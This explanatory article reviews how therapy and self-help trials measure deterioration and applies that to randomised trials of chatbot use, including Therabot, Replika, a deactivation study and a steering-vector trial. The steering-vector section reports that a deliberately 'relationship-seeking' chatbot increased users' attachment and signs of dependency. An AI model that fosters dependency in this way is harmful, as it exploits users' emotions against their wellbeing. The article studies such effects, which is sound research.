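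Small trials can miss a protective effect of treatment as easily as a harmful one. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, Matsumoto, Hamatani and colleagues (2026) studied 244 Japanese students who were anxious about being looked at. The students received a self-help book, an online course or a place on a waiting list. Both treatments clearly reduced average anxiety. At the three-month follow-up, deterioration was 11 percentage points less common with the book than on the waiting list, and 9 points less common with the course, but both intervals included zero. *A randomized controlled trial of a therapist-guided online intervention for depressed adults* included about 1,900 people, which may still be too few. Treated people deteriorated slightly less often than controls on one depression questionnaire (4.1 against 5.1 percent)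 and slightly more often on another (3.4 against 2.1 percent).

### What the pooled trials found

Researchers therefore combine trials. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 trials that compared psychotherapy with a control group and reported how many people deteriorated. Treated patients deteriorated 39 percent as often as controls (relative risk 0.39). Therapists would have to treat 20 patients to prevent one deterioration. The median deterioration rate in the therapy groups was 4 percent, but some trials had rates above 10 percent.

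The weakness of this analysis is that it had to leave out most of the trials. According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, only 18 of 289 otherwise suitable trials reported deterioration, and only three of those 18 met all four of the reviewers' quality criteria. If researchers are more likely to report deterioration when the figures favour the therapy, the pooled result will be biased in the therapy's favour.

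Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, made up for missing reports of deterioration by estimating it from figures that most trials publish. They assumed that scores after treatment follow a normal curve, and used each group's average and standard deviation to calculate the share beyond a cut-off. In 38 comparisons, about two months after the trials began, 6 percent of treated young people and 13 percent of controls had reliably deteriorated, a relative risk of 0.40. (The abstract gives 5.1 as the number of patients treated to prevent one deterioration, but the rates imply about 13, the figure in the results table.) McAleavey derived much higher rates from this meta-analysis by counting true worsening of any size.

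Estimating rates this way has its own drawbacks. To count patients whose symptoms had halved, Cuijpers and colleagues set the cut-off at half the group's average starting score. They seem to have counted deterioration similarly, with a cut-off somewhat above that average. If so, a patient who started far above the average and stayed there would count as worse. More seriously, a therapy that lowers the average score will nearly always appear to reduce deterioration. If it helped 97 patients in 100 and badly harmed three, the spread of scores would widen only slightly, and the estimated rate would still fall. The 2018 analysis avoids this problem because it used deterioration reported in the trials, so it is somewhat reassuring that the two analyses found almost the same relative risk.

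Using individual patients' records avoids both difficulties. Ebert and colleagues obtained these records for 2,079 people in trials of guided online self-help for depression, in which people work through a set course with feedback from a therapist or coach. By the end of treatment, 3.4 percent of the treated people and 7.6 percent of the controls had reliably deteriorated.

Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, pooled 13 trials of online courses that people follow without therapeutic support, the format closest to using a chatbot alone. Among the 3,805 participants, 5.8 percent of the treated group and 9.1 percent of the controls deteriorated. The odds of worsening in the treated group were 0.62 times those in the control group. This odds ratio is close to the relative risk when worsening is rare. When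 the researchers counted any rise of a point or more in symptom scores as deterioration, 26 percent of the treated group and 35 percent of the controls deteriorated.

However, more people also dropped out of self-guided treatment, about 28 percent against 22 percent of the controls. The analysis assumed that dropouts fared like similar people who stayed, which could miss some deterioration if people leave because they feel worse. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a small trial in which nobody who finished had deteriorated in either group. Counting every dropout as worse raised the deterioration rate to 11 percent in the treated group and left it at zero in the controls.

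*In the Absence of Effects* (Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring, 2019) examined non-response in the records of 2,866 patients from 29 Swedish trials of online cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety, depression and other problems. An earlier study of the same records had found that 5.8 percent of treated patients deteriorated. The 2019 analysis found that 26.8 percent of treated patients had not reliably changed, between four and five times the share who deteriorated.

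There is less evidence on apps. Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, found 171 trials of mental health apps, of which only 55 reported adverse events. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7 percent deteriorated. The odds ratio against controls was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01), which would put the controls' rate at about 8 percent. Linardon and colleagues conclude that the rates did not differ. The interval supports a slightly stronger conclusion, that in the trials that reported deterioration, apps are unlikely to have increased it on average and may have reduced it by a third.

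| Analysis | Treatment | Worse, treated | Worse, controls | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuijpers and colleagues, 2018 | Therapy for adult depression | 4% (median) | Not pooled | Relative risk 0.39 (0.27–0.57) |
| Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021 | Therapy for youth depression | 6% | 13% | Relative risk 0.40 (0.28–0.57) |
| Ebert and colleagues | Guided online self-help for depression | 3.4% | 7.6% | Relative risk 0.47 (0.29–0.75) |
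| Karyotaki and colleagues | Self-guided online therapy for depression | 5.8% | 9.1% | Odds ratio 0.62 (0.46–0.83) |
| Linardon and colleagues | Mental health apps | 6.7% | Not pooled | Odds ratio 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |

The advantage looks smaller where people have less human support, but this is only suggestive because the analyses also differ in many other ways. The advantage may also shrink over time. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, 7.9 percent of the app group and 13 percent of the controls had worse depression after eight weeks. At a later follow-up the rates were 9 and 10.1 percent, but only 40 percent of the app group and 59 percent of the controls were still responding.

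### What a net figure hides

Treatment can reduce deterioration overall and still cause a good deal of harm. Suppose, using the figures for young people, that exactly 13 in 100 worsen without treatment and 6 in 100 worsen with it. Some patients would worsen either way, some only with treatment, some only without it, and the rest in neither case. A trial observes each patient either with treatment or without it, so it cannot show which of these groups a patient belongs to.

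Let *a* be the number who would worsen either way. Then 6 − *a* patients worsen because of the treatment, and the treatment prevents worsening in 13 − *a*. Since neither number can be negative, *a* can be anything from 0 to 6.

| Worse either way | Worse only with treatment (harmed) | Worse only without treatment (spared) | Worse in neither case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 87 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 84 |
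| 0 | 6 | 13 | 81 |

Every row produces the same trial result. In the top row the therapy harms nobody, while in the bottom row it causes every deterioration in the treated group but still reduces the total because it prevents deterioration in 13 other people. A larger trial could not show which row is correct, since it would only measure the 6 and the 13 more precisely. In general, if a proportion *t* worsens with treatment and *c* without, the share harmed is at least *t* − *c* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *t* and 1 − *c*.

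The number of patients harmed by the treatment probably lies between the ends of the range. If worsening with treatment were independent of worsening without it, only 13 percent of the six would have worsened anyway, and the treatment would have harmed about five. But a bereavement or a lost job can make people worse whether or not they are in therapy, so the number harmed is likely lower than five. The range also covers only deterioration, so it leaves out patients whose recovery the therapy held back.

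Information collected before treatment can raise the minimum number of people the treatment must have harmed. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients left school early, and that 4 of them worsen with treatment and 2 without, while 2 of the other 80 worsen with treatment and 11 without. The totals are still 6 and 13, but the treatment must have harmed at least 2 of the early school leavers. Ebert and colleagues found a hint of this pattern. Among people with little education, 10.2 percent of the treated group deteriorated, compared with 6.3 percent of the controls, perhaps because the courses demanded a lot of reading and people who struggled with it lost hope. People with little education were also as likely as anyone else to benefit, so treatment may have widened the spread of their results in both directions, as Bergin thought therapy did.

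This evidence is weak, however, because the interval for the relative risk ran from 0.53 to 5.61 and education was one of many characteristics the researchers examined. Karyotaki and colleagues found no such effect in self-guided therapy, but about 90 percent of their participants whose education was recorded had finished high school, which left few who hadn't for comparison.

To lower the upper end of the range, researchers would have to identify people who are almost certain to worsen without treatment. If 10 of the 100 patients have a long record of relapse, for example, 9 of them might worsen without treatment and 5 with it, while 4 of the other 90 worsen without treatment and 1 with it. The treatment can then have harmed at most one of the ten, because only one would have stayed well without it, and at most one of the other 90, because only one of them worsens with it. The range shrinks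 from 0–6 to 0–2. Nobody can yet predict deterioration nearly that well. In the trials of self-guided therapy, none of age, sex, anxiety or the severity of depression at the start was clearly related to deterioration.

Researchers could also observe the same person several times with and without the treatment, in random order. If a man's mood drops each time he starts and recovers each time he stops, coincidence is unlikely to be the reason. This works only if the effect ends when the treatment does, but patients cannot unlearn what therapy has taught them. Another option is to ask the six patients why they got worse. They may be wrong, but it would help to know that four of them had lost their jobs and that the other two had stopped sleeping after a particular session.

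Bergin noticed a wider spread of scores in the treated group, which is also evidence against the top row of the table. A treatment that affected everyone identically would shift the scores without spreading them out. Equal spreads do not prove that a treatment affected everyone identically, because it can help some people and harm others while leaving the overall spread unchanged.

### Does waiting make people worse?

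All these calculations treat the control group's rate as the rate without treatment. But many control groups are waiting lists, and people on a waiting list may do worse than people researchers leave alone. Someone who expects therapy in three months may put off seeing a doctor or trying to change anything herself. Some researchers ask participants to hold off on seeking help. Matsumoto and colleagues, for example, told students on the waiting list not to seek face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy or information about social anxiety until the trial ended six months later.

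Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, examined the problem in 333 trials. Therapy had an average advantage of 0.95 standard deviations over waiting lists, but only 0.63 over usual care, the help patients would ordinarily get. The treated groups improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial. The difference came from the control groups, which improved by 0.64 standard deviations with usual care and 0.37 on a waiting list. This difference remained when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the trials, but not when they corrected for publication bias. They conclude that trials for adult depression should avoid using waiting lists as controls.

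This does not show that waiting does harm. People on waiting lists got better on average, and those in usual care may have improved more because usual care often includes treatment, not because waiting held the others back. A better comparison is between people waiting for treatment and people who have neither treatment nor the promise of it. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarises an older review in which therapies had a larger advantage over waiting lists than over no treatment. But in that review usual care looked as unfavourable as waiting, which does not fit the newer result.

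Expecting to get better may considerably affect how much patients improve. *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?* compares trials of treatments for depressed young people. Groups taking a placebo pill improved by 1.9 standard deviations, while control groups in psychotherapy trials improved by only 0.6. Patients on placebo believe that they may already be receiving treatment, and they usually see a clinician regularly. They may also differ from patients in psychotherapy trials at the outset, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to expectation.

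Evidence on deterioration itself is scarce. In the trials of guided online self-help, 7.5 percent of people deteriorated in inactive control groups, most of which were waiting lists, compared with 5.5 percent in active control groups, such as an online discussion forum. This difference is consistent with waiting making people worse, but only four comparisons had active controls, and it could easily be due to chance. The 2018 analysis of adult depression found no relation between the type of control group and the relative risk of deterioration.

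Waiting would have to do a lot of harm to explain the whole benefit in the youth trials. The therapies would come out as harmful only if waiting caused more than 7 of the 13 deteriorations per 100 controls, and only 12 of the 40 trials used waiting lists. The result for self-guided online therapy is more fragile. The gap there is 3.3 points, so the apparent protection would disappear if control conditions caused just over a third of the deterioration among controls. A chatbot trial with a waiting list would face the same doubt, especially if the people waiting gave up support they would normally have used.

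### Programmes that did harm

Most of these meta-analyses cover therapies that were already known to help on average. Trials of some other well-meant programmes had worse results, usually after a much longer follow-up.

In the 1980s and 1990s, many hospitals and emergency services tried to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by offering people a single debriefing session soon after a traumatic event. In the session, people went over what had happened and how they had felt. The psychiatrist Jonathan Bisson and colleagues tested this with burn patients in a trial published in 1997. Thirteen months later, 26 percent of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9 percent of the controls. The debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more distress at the start, which may explain part of the gap.

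A second trial, by Richard Mayou and colleagues, followed road accident victims for three years. Among those most distressed at first, people who had no debriefing tended to recover, while those who had it tended to stay ill. As with the early school leavers, a characteristic measured at the outset could be used to identify who was at risk. Without the control group, the doctors could easily have attributed the patients' lasting symptoms to the accident.

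Group programmes for antisocial young people are another example. *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme* (Frantz, Foran and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which young people at risk showed more delinquency, drinking, drug use and crime after group skills training. In the best-known trial, the psychologist Thomas Dishion and colleagues randomly assigned high-risk young teenagers to weekly groups or to other conditions. Relations at home improved at first, but within a year the teenagers from the groups were smoking more and their teachers reported more delinquent behaviour. The difference remained after three years. Dishion attributed this to the teenagers rewarding one another with laughter and attention for talking about breaking rules. Later reviewers have disputed how often such groups do harm.

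The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, has the longest follow-up. Its founders matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The counsellors visited the families for about five years on average and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. About thirty years after the programme ended, Joan McCord traced the men through official records and questionnaires. The treated men were more likely to have committed a second crime, and more showed signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance may account for some of the differences, but no clear difference favoured the programme. In a later analysis, the harm was concentrated among boys whom the programme had repeatedly sent to summer camp, where they spent weeks with other boys from the study.

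About two thirds of the men told McCord that the programme had helped them. It would have looked successful in a satisfaction survey, and perhaps also in a symptom questionnaire at the end of treatment, because the harm appeared years later in court and hospital records.

The trials in the meta-analyses could not have found harm of that kind. Karyotaki and colleagues used outcomes measured 6 to 16 weeks after the trials began. Ebert and colleagues had data from six months or more for only four comparisons, in which 6.0 percent of treated people and 5.3 percent of controls had deteriorated, a difference that chance could easily explain. Waiting lists also make longer comparisons harder, because a trial has no untreated group once the people waiting receive treatment.

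## Chatbot trials: giving people a chatbot and taking it away

Researchers have run several large randomised trials of chatbots since 2025, but few compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. In some, everyone talks to a chatbot, and researchers randomly assign only the kind of chatbot or the topic of conversation. Others follow therapy research and compare a chatbot with a waiting list or with no help at all. A recent trial paid regular ChatGPT users to stop. When everyone in a trial uses a chatbot, harm can go undetected, because the groups may end up the same even if chatbots made all of them worse.

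### When everyone talks to a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, set personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for) or set impersonal ones. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

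By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT caused these changes. They mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes. Participants randomly assigned to use voice ended a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to type. Those assigned to discuss set personal topics ended a little lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own topics.

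These comparisons adjust for how long people talked each day, which makes them harder to interpret. The expressive voice led people to talk for about 6 minutes a day, compared with a little over 4 for typing. If longer conversations make people lonelier, the adjusted comparisons leave out part of the harm caused by the voice.

In the most worrying result, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But nobody was assigned to heavy use, so people whose loneliness was already growing may have talked for longer because of it. Use was also modest, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and less than 28 for the heaviest user.

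Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a group without a chatbot. For 21 days, people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The researchers recruited 183 people and analysed the 155 who finished. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, a scale covering friendships, family and belonging. The Replika group had a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had gone by the third week.

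With 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the other, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, good or bad. Guingrich and Graziano also compared 31 Replika users who had signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness and low self-esteem, with the other 47. The vulnerable users did not report a greater effect on their social lives, but this comparison ignored the direction of the effect, so a person who found Replika very helpful counted the same as one who found it very harmful. In a separate analysis that accounted for direction, people who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships. Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62 percent of the other group said they had kept playing word games.

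### Making the chatbot warmer or cooler

The largest of the month-long trials varied the chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) computed a "steering vector" for Llama 3.1, an open language model. The vector is a set of numbers that can be added to the model's internal activity to make it more relationship-seeking. Adding it made the chatbot joke, describe feelings and show interest in the user as a friend might, while subtracting it made the chatbot cool and formal. The trial used five settings.

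In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 90 percent of participants finished, and dropout did not differ between groups. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

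The warm versions made people feel better immediately after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month. They also increased attachment. Compared with people who talked to the cool versions, people who talked to the warm ones were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot and weaker with the warmest.

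Even so, average mental health was about the same with warm and cool chatbots. Kirk and colleagues combined short questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into an emotional health score and a social health score. The difference between warm and cool chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

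The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy. To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the policy conversations did good, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one session. Emotional health was about the same in the emotional group as in the single-session group, and about 0.09 standard deviations better in the policy group. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations do no direct harm but take the place of conversations that would help more. This is plausible but uncertain, because people were not randomly assigned to the trials. The interval reported for the 0.09 figure is 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

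Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals, though not at their symptoms. For each person they estimated whether "liking" (how likeable and engaging the chatbot seemed) and "wanting" (sadness when the week's conversations ended) rose or fell over the month. For 23 percent of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, one more person showed this pattern (a "number needed to harm" of 23). The number was 11 for warm, emotional conversations compared with cool, political ones.

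These figures are the closest the trial comes to a rate of individual harm, but it is still unclear whether the people counted as showing signs of dependency are worse off. The researchers sorted people only by the direction of change, so this group could include someone whose scores barely moved. Small, random changes probably account for some of the 23 percent. They should affect the randomised groups equally, so the difference between groups is better evidence than the overall rate.

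### The trial that counted people who got worse

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did count them. They gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot had different instructions for each group. A ninth group talked to it about hobbies.

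Three quarters of the people who received personal advice later said they had followed it. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group's wellbeing was 0.09 points lower on the researchers' combined score, relative to the hobbies group. By the follow-up, the difference was close to zero. Luettgau and colleagues note that talking about hobbies gave people a temporary lift, so the early gap is not clear evidence of harm.

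The researchers measured deterioration with two short questionnaires, the PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety. Each has two questions and a total score from 0 to 6. The researchers defined worsening in two ways, first as a rise of at least two points and second as a rise from below 3 to 3 or above. A score of 3 is the usual threshold for possible illness. Around 6 to 8 percent of people in each group got worse, and the researchers found no difference between the groups.

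A person can cross the threshold by changing one answer by one step, so some of these people had probably not changed much. The rate is also close to the 7.5 percent that Economides and colleagues found over two weeks among untreated workers during a lockdown. The studies used different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the conversations caused many of the deteriorations.

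The trial also cannot rule out a modest effect. The hobbies group had only about 250 people, so the margin of error on the difference in rates is roughly three percentage points either way. If personal advice had raised the rate of worsening from 7 to 9 percent, the researchers would probably have missed it. They would also have missed any harm that comes from talking to a chatbot regardless of topic, since the hobbies group used one too. In addition, a second model checked every reply for harmful advice before the user saw it, and blocked at least one potentially harmful reply for 22 people. An ordinary chatbot might have shown them those replies.

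### Chatbots tested as treatments

The trials most like therapy research compare people given a chatbot as a treatment with people who go without one. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to deliver therapy. They recruited 210 adults who had marked symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 could use Therabot while the other 104 were on a waiting list. Average depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Four weeks later, scores were 7.9 and 4.2 points lower than at the start. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with Therabot.

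Heinz and colleagues reported these results as averages, but the standard deviations they gave allow a rough estimate of deterioration like the one Cuijpers and colleagues made for youth therapy. Changes in depression scores over the first four weeks had a standard deviation of 6.12 points with Therabot and 6.03 on the waiting list. If the changes were normally distributed, about 3 percent of the Therabot group and 10 percent of the waiting list would have worsened by more than 5.2 points, one of the thresholds researchers have used for reliable change on this questionnaire.

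Like theirs, this estimate favours any treatment that lowers the average score. The standard deviations are more informative. If Therabot had helped most people and badly harmed a sizeable minority, changes should have varied more in the Therabot group than in the control group, as Bergin found among therapy patients. They varied barely more. With so few people, this is weak evidence and can't exclude harm to two or three of those who used Therabot.

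*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ChatMind, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. ChatMind followed solution-focused therapy, in which the conversation moves quickly from the problem to a small step the person could take. Over three weeks, the researchers asked 44 people to complete nine sessions with ChatMind and 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 only filled in the questionnaires.

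Depression scores on the PHQ-9 improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. These differences (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations) are similar to the effects of some psychotherapies, but Kuta and colleagues note that both are smaller than the 3.3 points usually considered noticeable to patients. A second depression scale, an anxiety scale and a wellbeing scale showed no significant differences, and neither chatbot clearly did better than the other.

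The paper reports no adverse events and gives only averages for symptoms. According to the text, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, but a table lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71. Even if 92 is correct, 16 of the 44 people in the ChatMind group did not complete the final survey. If three of those 16 had got worse, they alone would put the group's deterioration rate at 7 percent.

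The comparison group also resembled a waiting list. Its members knew they would get access to ChatMind after three weeks, and the researchers asked them not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. People who would normally have talked to ChatGPT about their problems therefore had to stop, which may have made the two chatbots look better.

Treatment trials are often designed to detect an average effect. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting fall in distress after one session with a chatbot that encourages people to rethink their beliefs about a breakup. The researchers aimed to recruit 220 people, enough to detect an average difference of 0.30 standard deviations a week later. Detecting a rise in deterioration from 3 to 6 percent would have required about 1,500 people, by Ebert and colleagues' calculation.

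### Taking ChatGPT away

All these trials gave people something new to do, so they reveal little about people who have already used a chatbot for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a deactivation trial, a method from social media research in which researchers randomly assign some existing users to stop for a while. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked ChatGPT and other AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. The one-day block made the groups' expectations more alike, because everyone had agreed to stop and had some experience of stopping.

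Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for longer, which is one point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. People in this group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported. Emotional state, general wellbeing and hours worked did not change significantly.

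About 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for practical purposes, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking ChatGPT for a recipe, or for ideas at work, replaces a small exchange with a relative or colleague. Some participants described this, but only 7.7 percent of the written answers mentioned turning to people for things they would have asked an AI.

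People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they stopped using it, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more than lighter users. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, longer daily use went with more loneliness. If longer use had caused that loneliness, we would expect the heaviest users to benefit most from stopping. They didn't, which makes it a little more likely that lonelier people simply talk to ChatGPT for longer. But the two trials differ too much to settle the question, and the daily minutes in the trial where people stopped are the users' own estimates.

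### Who would stop for $40 a week

The trial admitted only people who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met all the conditions. Someone who depends on ChatGPT for her job, or who talks to it every night about her marriage, would probably want more than $40, so the trial leaves out many of the people who would miss it most. ChatGPT may harm some of them more than other users and help others more, so the effect of stopping could be larger for them or be in the opposite direction. People who accept the offer may also already suspect that they use AI too much, and may welcome a reason to stop.

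The payments probably also affected who stayed in the trial. The 14-day group received $80 if they kept to the rules, while the one-day group received $5.71. Both groups received the same additional pay for the surveys. At the end of the two weeks, 86 percent of the 14-day group answered the survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. Two weeks later, 442 of the original 625 participants responded, including 76 percent of the 14-day group and 66 percent of the one-day group.

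At this follow-up the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, although people were free to use AI again. Dropout could have distorted this figure. Assuming the 14-day users who didn't answer were like those who did, the effect would disappear only if the 110 missing one-day users were nearly half a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day users who answered. That would be a large difference, but it is not impossible if contented people were the least interested in filling in another survey for little money. Zhao and colleagues used statistical methods that allow for dropout, but these assume that the data already collected can account for who left.

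It is also unclear why the effect lasted. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not significant.

When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 41.5 percent of the answers described an improvement, 42.3 percent little or no change, and 8.8 percent a change that was mixed or for the worse. If everyone who completed the final survey answered, that last figure is about 23 people. The researchers give no matching figures for the one-day group, some of whom must also have had a bad two weeks. Even so, taking a chatbot away can have negative effects, as it did for the Soulmate users, though feeling worse after stopping doesn't mean that a person benefited from starting.

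### Weighing benefit against harm

The measured benefits in these trials are larger than the measured harms. The treatment trials found average improvements in depression of more than 0.4 standard deviations, while the largest harm to loneliness or emotional health in any of the randomised comparisons was 0.16, at the follow-up of the deactivation trial. But the treatment trials were small, and people in their comparison groups were waiting for a chatbot or had agreed not to use one. The Therabot trial also selected people for their symptoms or their risk of an eating disorder, so most of them had more room to improve than the general public.

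Expectations could have affected the results of both the treatment trials and the deactivation trial. Participants in the treatment trials knew whether they had a chatbot, and may have felt better because they expected to. Participants in the deactivation trial knew how long they had stopped using one, and many people believe that a break from technology is good for them. This is as much a reason to discount the fall in loneliness as the improvement with ChatMind.

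Both results may be true. Kuta and colleagues measured depression but not loneliness, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness but used no depression scale. A person could become less depressed by talking to a chatbot and also see less of her friends, and neither trial would have recorded both changes. Kirk and colleagues measured both depression and loneliness, and found almost no difference in either between people given warm chatbots and people given cool ones. But everyone in their main trial had a chatbot, so the result is better evidence about the effect of a chatbot's manner than about the effect of having one.

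### How an average of zero can hide people who got worse

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | What it reports about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Averages, and trends with daily use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | Averages and correlations only |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warmer or cooler versions | Averages for symptoms; share showing signs of dependency |
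| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | A chat about hobbies | 6–8% worse in each group |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | 4 weeks, follow-up at 8 | Waiting list | Averages, with the spread of changes |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 | 3 weeks | Questionnaires only | Averages only |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks, follow-up 2 weeks later | Stopping for one day | Averages; written answers from one group |

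Most of these trials would not reveal a small group of people who got much worse. In the comparison of warm and cool chatbots, the average difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations. If the warm chatbot made 5 percent of people worse by a full standard deviation and everyone else better by about 0.05, the effects would cancel out and produce that same average. Even if nobody benefited, the average would fall by only 0.05, which is at the edge of the interval that Kirk and colleagues report. The warm chatbot might also have greatly helped one person in 20 and left the others very slightly worse off.

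Researchers could look for such a group in the spread of the scores. Changes in score would show the harm more clearly than final scores because they vary less from person to person. If final scores have a standard deviation of 1, the harmed 5 percent would raise it only to about 1.03, too little to notice with 800 people in each group. If changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.6, the same harm would raise it to about 0.64, which a trial of that size might just detect. As in therapy trials, though, harm that fell mainly on people who would otherwise have improved might leave the spread unchanged.

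Counting the people whose symptoms reliably worsened would be more direct, and Kirk and colleagues probably have the data to do it. About 1,820 people finished their main trial, including roughly 730 who had a warm chatbot and 730 who had a cool one, which is close to the 750 per group in Ebert and colleagues' calculation. The count would be crude because the trial's depression and anxiety questionnaire has only four questions, but Kirk and colleagues could check whether the same people also got worse on the trial's five-question wellbeing scale and eight-question loneliness scale.

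## Where the therapy trial does not fit unsupervised use

Even a trial as large as the one by Kirk and colleagues applies most directly to people who talk to an assigned chatbot for a few minutes each weekday. Researchers developed the therapy trial for treatments delivered by clinicians, and eight of its usual conditions are weaker or absent when people use a chatbot alone for as long as they like.

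| Condition | In a therapy trial | In unsupervised chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Defined treatment | A manual sets out what the therapist does | Replies differ from user to user and week to week |
| Known dose | Patients have a planned number of sessions | People use it for minutes a week or hours a night |
| Start and end | Researchers fix both in advance | Use often grows gradually and may never end |
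| Stable product | The manual stays the same throughout | The company can change the model overnight |
| Screening | Researchers often exclude people in crisis | Almost anyone can open an account |
| Consent | Patients agree to treatment for a particular problem | Users may come for recipes and later start confiding |
| Supervision | A clinician can step in when a patient gets worse | Usually nobody is watching |
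| Comparison group | Controls go without the treatment | Controls may already have a chatbot of their own |

### The treatment, the dose and the end date

Chatbot users each receive different replies, even when they use the same model. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses four weeks of conversations with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Over that time, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. It also set limits more often with users whose distress came from within, or referred them elsewhere more often. If some kinds of reply harm people and others help about as many, a trial's average will understate the harm from the worst conversations.

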